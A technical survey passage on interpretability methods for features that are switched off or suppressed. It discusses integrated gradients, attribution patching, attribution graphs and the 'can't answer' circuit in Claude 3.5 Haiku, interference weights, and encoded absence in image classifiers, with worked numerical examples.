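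The division can also look arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and final values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole effect to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values give each input half, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". If the inputs were two absent features, a researcher who relied on integrated gradients would drop the second, even though the first has no effect without it.

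Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by showing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The researcher still has to choose the endpoints, and for an absent feature that choice involves most of the judgement.

### What the "on" value assumes

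Choosing v assumes that the feature could plausibly have had that strength on this prompt. The result can depend heavily on the choice:

| Final strength of s | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 |

A researcher could take v from a contrast prompt, use the feature's average strength when it is on, or try several values. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" in the later DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. For DNA, one of their solutions was to average the scores over many shuffled versions of each sequence. The equivalent for an absent feature would be to average over several contrast prompts.

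Using a straight line also assumes that the network's response to a half-strength feature is informative. SAE features with a JumpReLU threshold never have small positive activations, so part of the average comes from states that the network never produces. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about Shapley values, which mix parts of the input with parts of the baseline and may create inputs unlike anything in training. The same objection seems to apply to the blends along a straight line.

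Moving features together also assumes that they could all have been on at once. That is reasonable for features that share a contrast prompt, but it would make no sense for all the absent features in a dictionary of millions, because their combined directions would swamp the activations.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used integrated gradients to find the SAE features behind particular behaviours of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at every layer, then treated each SAE feature as a component of the network. They also scored each SAE's reconstruction error to account for effects that its features did not capture.

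One of Marks and colleagues' tasks is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The two prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They move each feature from its value on the first prompt to its value on the second and compute the gradient at ten points along the way. A feature for plural nouns that is off after "teacher" and on after "teachers" would move from off to on. (The paper's printed formula adds up the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which inflates every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.) When they have only one prompt, they use zero as the baseline, and absent features again score zero.

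One set of passes can move all the features in a layer together, but a feature that depends on an earlier one needs its own set. The extra computation over attribution patching therefore grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. Marks and colleagues accepted the extra computation because their model was small.

Attribution patching and integrated gradients were both compared with exact patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate for SAE features, but it sometimes underestimated their effects, mainly in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, but its extra gradients improved the estimates little for most features. The comparison doesn't separate features that were off from features that were on, so the improvement for absent features could be larger or smaller.

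In the resulting circuits, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison is unfair to neurons because each error term combines a whole layer's unexplained activity. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and recovered only 21% of the behaviour.

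They also used the scores to repair a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the features with large effects and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

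These scores used a zero baseline, so a feature for female pronouns would have scored zero on every biography without them. It could still rank highly, because the researchers averaged scores over many biographies, including some where the feature was on. A zero baseline is less of a problem when finding what a model relies on across a varied dataset than when explaining its answer to one prompt.

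### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the same idea to the connections, or edges, between attention heads and feed-forward layers. To keep the computation from growing with depth, they mix the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model first turns tokens into. The method runs the network on five mixtures, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts. It uses the same five mixtures for every edge, so it takes about five times as much computation as plain edge attribution patching.

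The researchers judged the resulting circuits by their faithfulness. They ran the network on the original prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the contrast prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full model's performance, and 0 means performance is no better than on the contrast prompt. On GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges, they tested six tasks:

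| Task | Plain gradient and integrated gradients | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Both level off at 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Choosing a pronoun for a profession | Both eventually exceed 0.8 | Better in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Giving a later year | Integrated gradients ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Naming a capital's country | Integrated gradients ahead by at least 0.2 | No clear advantage |
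| Verb agreement | Plain gradient fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoids this failure |
| Naming a word's category | At 2,000 edges, plain gradient is halfway to full faithfulness and one version of integrated gradients reaches it | Lower than the best version of integrated gradients |

Verb agreement depends on the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer. The plain gradient underrated this edge, which matches the early-layer errors that Marks and colleagues found. Integrated gradients gave it a high score. Integrated gradients also did better in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B wherever the two methods clearly differed, although these tests used only 100 examples per task.

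The version that succeeded on word categories used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric. The divergence has zero gradient on the unmodified prompt, so plain attribution patching cannot use it, but its gradient is nonzero on the blended prompts.

The integrated scores produced better circuits, but they were not more accurate by every measure. They correlated with exact patching at above 0.8 on every task, more closely than the plain scores did. But their errors were not consistently smaller, and they ranked the full set of edges less accurately. They ranked edges better mainly among the top 50 or so. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this is why the circuits work better, since most of the other edges hardly matter.

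They also found that a circuit can contain the right components and still fail. The smallest plain-gradient circuit with at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit for choosing names had a faithfulness of 0. This weakens the evidence from Syed and colleagues, who judged circuits by their overlap with hand-made ones.

A simpler method, averaging just two gradients, one from each prompt, matched integrated gradients on every task except verb agreement. For s, the two gradients are 0 and 2, so their average is 1, and multiplying by the strength of 5 gives the correct score of 5. The score is correct because the threshold is halfway between off and on. If s had no effect until it reached 4, its true effect at strength 5 would be 2, but the two-gradient score would still be 5. Even so, a score above zero is enough to put s on a shortlist for exact patching.

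With too few steps, integrated gradients can miss s. Hanna and colleagues place their points between the prompts and at the original prompt, but not at the contrast prompt. If we move s directly through these points, five steps put it at strengths of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives a score of 4. Two steps put it at 2.5 and 0, both too weak to have any effect, so the score is 0. In their tests, two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for the task about years, while three or more worked well.

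Blending at the input causes another problem for SAE features, because their activations may not rise steadily as the prompt changes. Suppose s stays off for the first 80% of the blend, then rises evenly to 5. It is above its threshold for only the last 10%, so its average slope is 0.2 and its score is 1, a fifth of its true effect. The scores also may no longer add up to the change in the metric. Hanna and colleagues tested heads and layers, so we don't know how often this happens with SAE features. Marks and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the features themselves, which takes more computation.

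### Benchmark comparisons

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuit-finding methods on choosing names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, using models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method supplied circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. One measure is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, so a lower score is better. Attribution methods and methods that learn by optimisation which components to keep were among the best.

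According to Arora and colleagues, the two best attribution methods on the benchmark are plain edge attribution patching with contrast prompts and the version of integrated gradients that blends inputs. On Llama 3.1, the plain method had an average distance of 0.08 over five tasks or task variants, which rose to 0.15 when average activations replaced the contrast prompts. Integrated gradients applied to whole components instead of edges had a distance of 0.41. Averaging the gradient evidently did not make up for the detail lost by scoring whole components, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

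The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can locate a particular concept inside a network. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons on this track. A more accurate score for an absent feature is of limited use if the feature matches the concept poorly.

Recent papers balance computation against accuracy differently. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) approximates feature effects with attribution patching. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses the integrated version for edges because gradients can vanish in deep networks, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes integrated versions for both components and edges as improvements on a single local gradient.

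### Relevance propagation as a cheaper substitute

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output backward through its layers, using a separate rule for each kind of layer to divide the output among that layer's inputs. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules in attribution patching. The method still multiplies the difference in activations between two prompts by a coefficient from the backward pass, but it computes that coefficient with the propagation rules instead of the ordinary gradient. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

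Several rules treat part of a calculation as constant during the backward pass, such as the attention weights or the divisor in layer normalisation. Another rule halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. If the quantities are 3 and 4, gradient times activation gives each a score of 12, for a total of 24, although their product is 12. Halving the gradient gives each a score of 6, so the total matches the product.

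Jafari and colleagues compared relevance propagation with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts about choosing names. It matched exact patching more closely than attribution patching did across eight models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, with the largest gains for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance propagation. The fixed divisor may explain much of the gain in the residual stream, since Nanda attributed many of attribution patching's errors there to layer normalisation. For verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance propagation produced SAE feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, without the extra passes.

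Arora and colleagues used the same approach to find their circuits of about 200 neurons. They also used it in place of the gradient in the two leading attribution methods on the benchmark, and concluded that it works well for both individual neurons and edges between large components.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relevance propagation and DeepLIFT because two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. For example, this approach gave feature q a score of 3 earlier because it treated min(q, 3) as a single step, which becomes 0.75q when q is 4. We can write the same function as 3 − max(0, 3 − q). At q = 4, the inner term is max(0, −1), which is off, so its coefficient is zero and q scores 0. Integrated gradients gives q a score of 3 in both cases, because it depends only on the function's values and slopes.

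The same limitation affects absent features below a threshold. For a unit of the form max(0, x), the rule leaves the ordinary gradient unchanged, so feature s gets the same two scores as with attribution patching, 0 or 10, depending on which prompt supplies the coefficient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes its coefficients from the run that receives the patch. A researcher who does the same to test the effect of switching s on will get a score of 0.

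## Features held off by other features

The scores described so far measure a feature's effect on the metric, so they can show that an absent feature would change the output, but not why it is off. Explaining why a suppressed feature is off requires scores for the effects of features on each other, which attribution graphs contain. Researchers usually leave absent features out of these graphs, although the calculation behind them works for absent features too.

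### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from a copy of the model in which transcoder features replace the feed-forward layers. An SAE reconstructs a network's activations at one point as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) credits transcoders to Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) and Ge and colleagues (2024). In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

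The best copy of an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants when they study a single prompt. They also hold the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and its only nonlinear steps are the features' own thresholds. Before its threshold is applied, each feature is exactly a weighted sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) makes the same point about transcoders and the outputs of attention heads.

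The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the amount by which one unit of the source raises or lowers the target before its threshold. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. An edge is therefore an activation-weighted score with a zero baseline, with the target feature in place of the metric.

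Negative edges represent inhibition. On the Michael Jordan prompt, features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". *ADAG* (2026) groups neurons automatically. On a prompt whose answer is "Austin", it found a group that it labelled as opposing southern capitals, and switching that group off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. Both inhibited targets are possible next tokens, which the graph includes, but it leaves out any feature that inhibition has switched off.

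An absent feature's outgoing edges are all zero, but leaving it out of the graph also removes its incoming edges, which may be large. If feature k holds feature u off, the edge from k to u is strongly negative, but it is missing from the graph because u is. Feature k may be dropped as well. The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output, typically about one in ten, and measure that influence along paths through the graph. If k affects the output only by holding u off, no path leads from k to the output, and k appears to have no influence.

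Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features matter to a response, and that this is sometimes false. In a review of circuit research by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list the problem as an open question, noting that a graph can explain what a model did on a prompt but not why it didn't do something else.

### The "can't answer" features

The Anthropic team encountered this problem in a companion study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. It apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The attribution graph traced the apology to a group of features that the researchers call "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features for conversations between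 a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are off or only weakly active on this prompt, so an ordinary graph would give no reason to look at them. The researchers knew about these features from the Batkin prompt, so they computed the edges into them on the Jordan prompt. They found that features for known entities and for questions with known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features. Features for Michael Jordan had activated both inhibiting groups.

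The researchers then intervened on the circuit. On the Batkin prompt, they switched on the "known answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. On the Jordan prompt, they inhibited the same features, and the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The Jordan experiment tests suppression more directly, because the "known answer" features hold other features off on that prompt. Its result is less clear, though, since the model did not plainly refuse. Switching on the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal either. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

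The circuit also helps to explain a mistake. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably in response to his familiar name. Strongly inhibiting these features made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper. Active features that respond to a familiar name, even when the model can't answer correctly, therefore explain the missing refusal.

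Ameisen and colleagues' general strategy is to compare pairs of prompts and focus on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This shares a limitation with attribution patching, which is that the researcher must first think of a contrasting prompt, here the one about Michael Batkin. Attribution patching between the two prompts could also have found the "can't answer" features, but its score for them measures their effect on the metric. To identify the features that suppress them, the researcher needs the edges into them.

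Comparing prompts can also show that a feature is off because it lacks input. The same team studied a disguised request for weapon instructions, which the model started to answer before it refused. Its features for harmful requests were at most weakly active at first. After comparing the request with an undisguised version, the researchers suspected that the model had identified the weapon but had not yet connected it with a request for instructions. Activating a feature for that combination switched on the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse at once. The harmful-request features had apparently lacked an input, so searching for features that suppressed them would not have helped.

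### Taking the target before its threshold

A small formula shows how to attribute a feature's absence to its suppressor. Let u be a "can't answer" feature, x its input from the conversation, and k a "known answer" feature:

u = max(0, x − 2k)

On the Jordan prompt, suppose x = 3 and k = 2. The value before the threshold, h = x − 2k, is −1, so u is off. The slopes depend on which of these two quantities we differentiate:

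| Target | Slope with respect to x | Slope with respect to k |
|---|---|---|
| u, after the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| h, before the threshold | 1 | −2 |

A small change in x or k leaves u at zero, so the first row gives no information. The second row gives edges of 3 × 1 = 3 from x and 2 × (−2) = −4 from k, which sum to −1. Removing k removes the −4, so h rises to 3 and u activates with a value of 3.

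Suppose also that the metric rises by 3 for each unit of u. Removing k then raises the metric by 9. The gradient score of u is 3, so u can be found by its gradient score. The gradient score and the activation-weighted score of k are both zero, because the gradient from the metric back to k passes through u's threshold.

Integrated gradients doesn't necessarily solve this. If x and k rise together from zero to 3 and 2, h falls steadily from 0 to −1, so feature u stays off along the whole path and k's score is again zero. A path that moves only k, from 2 to 0, gives the correct effect because u turns on once k falls below 1.5, but this method needs a separate path for each possible suppressor.

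To find what holds a feature off, we therefore have to use the target feature's value before its threshold is applied. Ameisen and colleagues define their weights this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the computation, which starts the backward pass at the target feature's input instead of its activation. One pass gives the edges from every source to that target, whether the target is on or off. The gradient score already ignores the source feature's threshold, and this method also ignores the target's.

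A strong negative edge is still not enough to show that a feature is suppressed:

| Situation | x | k | h | u now | u after removing k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an unknown name | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Question about a known name | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Known name, but no question | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The edge from k is −4 in both of the last two rows. With no question, u would be off anyway, so k is not the reason for its absence. Feature u counts as suppressed only if its positive inputs would take it past the threshold once k is gone. (For a feature with a JumpReLU threshold, h has to pass that threshold instead of zero.)

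In the first row, the edge from k is zero because k is off, although its weight is still −2. Attribution on the Batkin prompt therefore doesn't show the suppressor. Similarly, *What is Missing?* (2026) finds strong inhibition in image models only after inserting the missing concept. The researcher needs the Batkin prompt to find u and the Jordan prompt to find k.

### Features "one ablation away"

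Ameisen and colleagues would prefer a method that doesn't rely on the researcher to think of the right pair of prompts. They suggest ablating features and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the notation above, an absent feature t qualifies if some active feature s satisfies

hₜ − (edge from s to t) > threshold of t

On the Jordan prompt, −1 − (−4) = 3, so u qualifies.

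The search seems computationally manageable if it starts from the active features. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 to ablate. The run after each ablation gives the new value of every feature in the dictionary, including all those that have become active. Starting from the targets would be far slower. Ameisen and colleagues normally compute edges with one backward pass per target, which would mean 30 million passes per token.

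They offer this as a possibility and report no results. Redundancy is one likely difficulty. Suppose two features, each with an activation of 2 and a weight of −2, hold u off. Then h = 3 − 4 − 4 = −5. Removing either feature leaves h at −1, so u stays off and the search misses it. This could be common, because Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in the same graph. They group these features by hand, and the "can't answer" circuit has groups of suppressors. Ablating one group at a time would catch more suppressed features, but someone would have to choose the groups.

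The search could also return features that have little to do with the answer, since a feature just below its threshold may activate after almost any change. Multiplying each feature's new activation by its gradient score would help sort them. For u this gives 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the true effect because the metric is linear in u. In a real network the product would only be an estimate, with the weaknesses of any gradient taken at zero.

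The graph treats attention weights as constants, so it also has no edges for suppression that works by changing those weights. One feature may hold another off by changing which tokens an attention head attends to, so that information from an earlier token never reaches the second feature's position. An ablation that also keeps the weights fixed will miss the same suppressors.

Researchers who suspect that particular inactive features matter can add them to a graph by hand. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up some of the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody has guessed. Recent work has often kept the original restriction to active features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) both do so, and the latter allows up to 100,000 active features per graph.

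The evidence that the graphs are accurate is also limited to active features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They divided each effect by the later feature's original activation, which is impossible when that activation is zero. The result is good evidence about connections between active features, but it doesn't measure how well an edge predicts that an absent feature will become active. They do mention that initially inactive features could respond to an ablation and dampen its effect.

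### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

With transcoders, part of an edge is the same on every prompt. A source feature writes a fixed vector into the residual stream, and a later feature reads the stream with fixed encoder weights. The direct part of the edge is

aₛ × Vₛₜ, with Vₛₜ = (decoder direction of s) · (encoder weights of t)

If a feature writes at several layers, its decoder directions for the layers between s and t are summed. *Circuit Insights* describes the key innovation of transcoders as this split between a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on the transcoder's weights. SAEs don't allow the same split across a feed-forward layer, because the layer's nonlinearity lies between the two sets of features.

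Suppose s has the decoder direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) and t has the encoder weights (1, 2, 2). Then V = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so each unit of s lowers t's pre-threshold value by 1. V is the same on every prompt, even when s, t or both are off. The fixed weights for t therefore show every feature that could directly drive or suppress it. In principle, a researcher could look for suppressors of the "can't answer" features this way without a prompt about Michael Jordan.

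The list covers only influence that passes directly through the residual stream at one token. Attention carries information between tokens by an amount that depends on the prompt, so suppression by a feature at an earlier token will not appear in the list. A large negative weight also doesn't show that the two features ever interact in practice.

### Interference between unrelated features

Because feature directions can't all be at right angles, the dot product of one feature's decoder direction and another's encoder weights is usually somewhat above or below zero, even if the features are unrelated. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe them as real connections that are essentially noise, because they either worsen the network's predictions or don't improve them.

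An Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, finds examples in a one-layer transformer small enough to examine in detail. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out the direct connections between its tokens, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. The largest output weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

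In the one-layer model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so we can't remove interference just by ignoring small weights. A feature for Chinese text has large weights that are mostly helpful, while the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words point to Arabic script. A weight's measured effect on the output is a better guide to whether it can be ignored. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01.

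Ameisen and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their 18-layer model. They compared the weights between features with the features' activity on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They caution that a larger sample might include tokens where these connections are used, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

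Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = Vₛₜ × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

The adjustment greatly improved the list of strongest connections for a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of these connections had been hard to interpret, and afterward more of them were obviously related to games. *Circuit Insights* objects that the adjusted weights can differ a lot from the original ones and depend on the dataset. Ameisen and colleagues also note that the adjustment makes some extremely small weights large.

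The adjustment has a more basic flaw for suppressed features, because it removes the strongest suppressors from the list along with the interference. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, so the average of aₛ × aₜ is zero and so is the adjusted weight. Ameisen and colleagues recognise that filters based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory weights.

Given the formula for u, the adjusted weight can perversely move closer to 0 as k suppresses u more strongly. Suppose x is 3 on every prompt and k is active on half of them. If k has an activation of 1 on those prompts, it lowers u there from 3 to 1. The average of k × u is 0.5 and the average of u is 2, so the adjusted weight is −2 × 0.25 = −0.5. If k instead has an activation of 2, it switches u off completely on those prompts, and the adjusted weight is 0.

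Keeping every large negative weight would not solve the problem, because such weights can connect features that would never have been on together even without the weight. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of features that never occur together and found some very large negative weights between the sets. These weights probably arise because they do no damage. When a feature from one set is on, those in the other set should be off anyway, and pushing them further below zero changes nothing.

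A better test is whether the target would have been on without the source. We can build this into the adjustment by replacing aₜ with the activation t would have if s were removed. The results for k and u are:

| Relationship between k and u | Adjusted weight from co-occurrence | Adjusted weight with k removed |
|---|---|---|
| k weakens u (k = 1 on half the prompts) | −0.5 | −1 |
| k switches u off (k = 2 on half the prompts) | 0 | −2 |
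| k is on only where x = 0, so u would be off anyway | 0 | 0 |

The last column distinguishes negative weights that suppress a feature from those that make no difference. It averages the "one ablation away" test over a dataset. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a counterfactual version of its measure for some weights and reports that this version helps with inhibition. For a large model, the main obstacle is the number of feature pairs. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 900 trillion pairs, so a researcher would have to choose a few targets first.

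Ameisen and colleagues also deal with interference by restricting the features to a narrow subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as those from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 to features for numbers ending in 5. This filter should remove fewer inhibitory links than one that requires two features to be active together, because it only requires each feature to be active somewhere in the set. With a set of questions about both famous and invented people, it would keep the "known answer" and "can't answer" features and the negative weights between them.

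## Concepts whose absence raises a neuron's activation in image classifiers

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku about an invented person, its "can't answer" features are active partly because no "known answer" features are suppressing them. An active feature can therefore carry information about something missing. *What is Missing?* studies this in image classifiers and calls it an encoded absence. For example, a classifier might predict "Irish Setter" partly because a photograph has none of the features typical of other breeds. Here the neuron to explain is active, and a concept is missing from the image.

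### How a neuron encodes an absence

The definition compares two versions of the same input x, one with a concept C and one without it. A neuron encodes the absence of C in that context if

activation(x with C) < activation(x without C)

This definition is causal because it concerns the effect of adding the concept while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. The activation only has to fall, not reach zero. A concept can be any family of image patterns, named or not, that affect the neuron in the same way. This makes the definition easy to satisfy, since almost any neuron with a negative incoming weight has some pattern that lowers its activation.

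In many image classifiers, neurons replace negative values with zero. Such a neuron can encode the absence of a concept if it has a source of positive input and a negative weight from a detector for that concept. Without the positive input, the neuron would output zero whether or not the concept was present. This input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant.

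Suppose a detects the features of a border collie, b detects those of a Leonberger (another breed of dog), and a third neuron computes n = max(0, a − 2b):

| Image | a | b | Value before the threshold | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border collie | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Border collie with a Leonberger partly in view | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Border collie beside a Leonberger | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Leonberger | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

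The neuron responds most to the first image, and the absence of a Leonberger is part of the reason.

### Two ways to reveal the missing concept

A researcher would normally explain n on an image that activates it, such as the first one. On that image, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 3 to a and 0 to b, because b is zero in both the image and the baseline. Pixel-level scores can't highlight a Leonberger either, because the image doesn't contain one.

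Feature visualisation, which looks for images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, has the same limitation. The images it finds for n would contain border collies but no Leonbergers or teapots, and a viewer could not tell from them which absence raises n's activation.

The researchers adapt both methods. Their first remedy is attribution on images of other classes:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as "border collie".
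2. Take images from other classes, including Leonbergers.
3. Compute the attribution of the "border collie" output on these images, although it is the wrong answer for them.
4. Look for regions with strongly negative scores.

On the second image in the table, b scores −2, which shows that it inhibits n. On the third image, n is off, so both scores are zero unless the researcher computes attributions for n's value before the threshold, as with suppressed features. This problem doesn't usually affect a classifier's final outputs, because they usually have no threshold.

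The second remedy is visualisation by minimisation, which looks for inputs that make the neuron's value before the threshold as low as possible. It uses this value because every inhibiting image would give zero after the threshold. The search can adjust an image step by step, starting from noise, or look through real photographs for the patches with the lowest values. *Feature Visualization* (2017) briefly mentions that optimisation can produce both very negative and very positive examples. It also warns that unconstrained optimisation tends to produce noisy patterns that don't occur in real images. The ImageNet experiments described below avoid that problem by using patches of real photographs.

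### A motion detector and a green pixel

The researchers first tested the remedies on a network they built by hand, so they knew the right explanation. The network is based on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of motion vision in insects. Some fruit fly neurons respond to motion in one direction and are less active when there is motion in the opposite direction. This helps the fly react properly to an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once.

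The network takes two consecutive video frames. Its first layer measures left-to-right motion, L, and right-to-left motion, R, and its second layer computes two outputs:

output 1 = L − R

output 2 = 0.5L + 0.5R

One test video contains only left-to-right motion and the other contains both directions. Standard attribution and visualisation explained output 2 correctly, but for output 1 they showed only the left-to-right motion. Attributing output 1 on the video with both directions gave the right-to-left motion a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion. For output 2, the lowest value was zero, which correctly suggests that nothing inhibits it.

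They then trained a small network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image had 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels, and half of the 20,000 training images also had a green one. In the trained network, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a detector for the other colours and a negative weight from a detector for green. Standard attribution of this output highlighted only the other colours, whereas attribution on images with a green pixel gave that pixel a negative score.

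The remedies also revealed, unexpectedly, that red and blue pixels inhibited the "green" output, although their number is unrelated to the right answer. A network can therefore encode the absence of a feature even when doing so isn't useful to it. Training this small network was unreliable, so the researchers trained it five times and reported the best run.

### ImageNet classifiers

For a more realistic test, the researchers used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The average activations were:

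| Network | No patch | Random patch | Neuron's least activating patch | Neuron's most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches were a control for the effect of pasting anything into a photograph. In VGG19, they lowered the average activation by about 10%, while the least activating patches lowered it by about 68%. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas describes neurons with logical formulas that can include "not". Patches chosen from its "not" terms lowered the activations barely more than random patches did.

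The least activating patches had a statistically significant inhibitory effect on all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. The definition is so broad that the size of the effect is more informative than these counts. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last of the network's four main blocks but modest in the middle two. In the third block, for example, the average was 0.24 with a random patch and 0.18 with a least activating one.

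To test whether lowering one neuron's activation changes a classifier's prediction, the researchers found the most important final-layer neuron for each correctly classified image and pasted that neuron's eight least activating patches around the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% when the patches were random.

Most of that difference probably has little to do with absence. A patch showing part of another animal inhibits the original neuron, but it also supplies evidence for the other animal. When the researchers allowed the patches to lower activations but not raise any, the answer changed for only 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This is a better estimate of the effect of inhibition alone, though it may be too low because they chose the patches to inhibit just one neuron.

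The researchers also examined which concepts inhibit each neuron. In several cases, patches from closely related classes inhibited a neuron that responds to one class, as with border collies and Leonbergers. The researchers suggest that this helps with fine distinctions, since telling two similar breeds apart involves ruling one out. Their evidence is three example neurons, and for each they hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches. For two of these neurons, the full set of eight showed several different concepts.

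### Do the least activating images mean anything?

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to distrust images that minimise a neuron's value. First, the threshold discards negative values, so making a neuron more negative on one image than on another does not help the network. Second, in later layers the most inhibiting images seem to have no meaningful relation to the most exciting ones.

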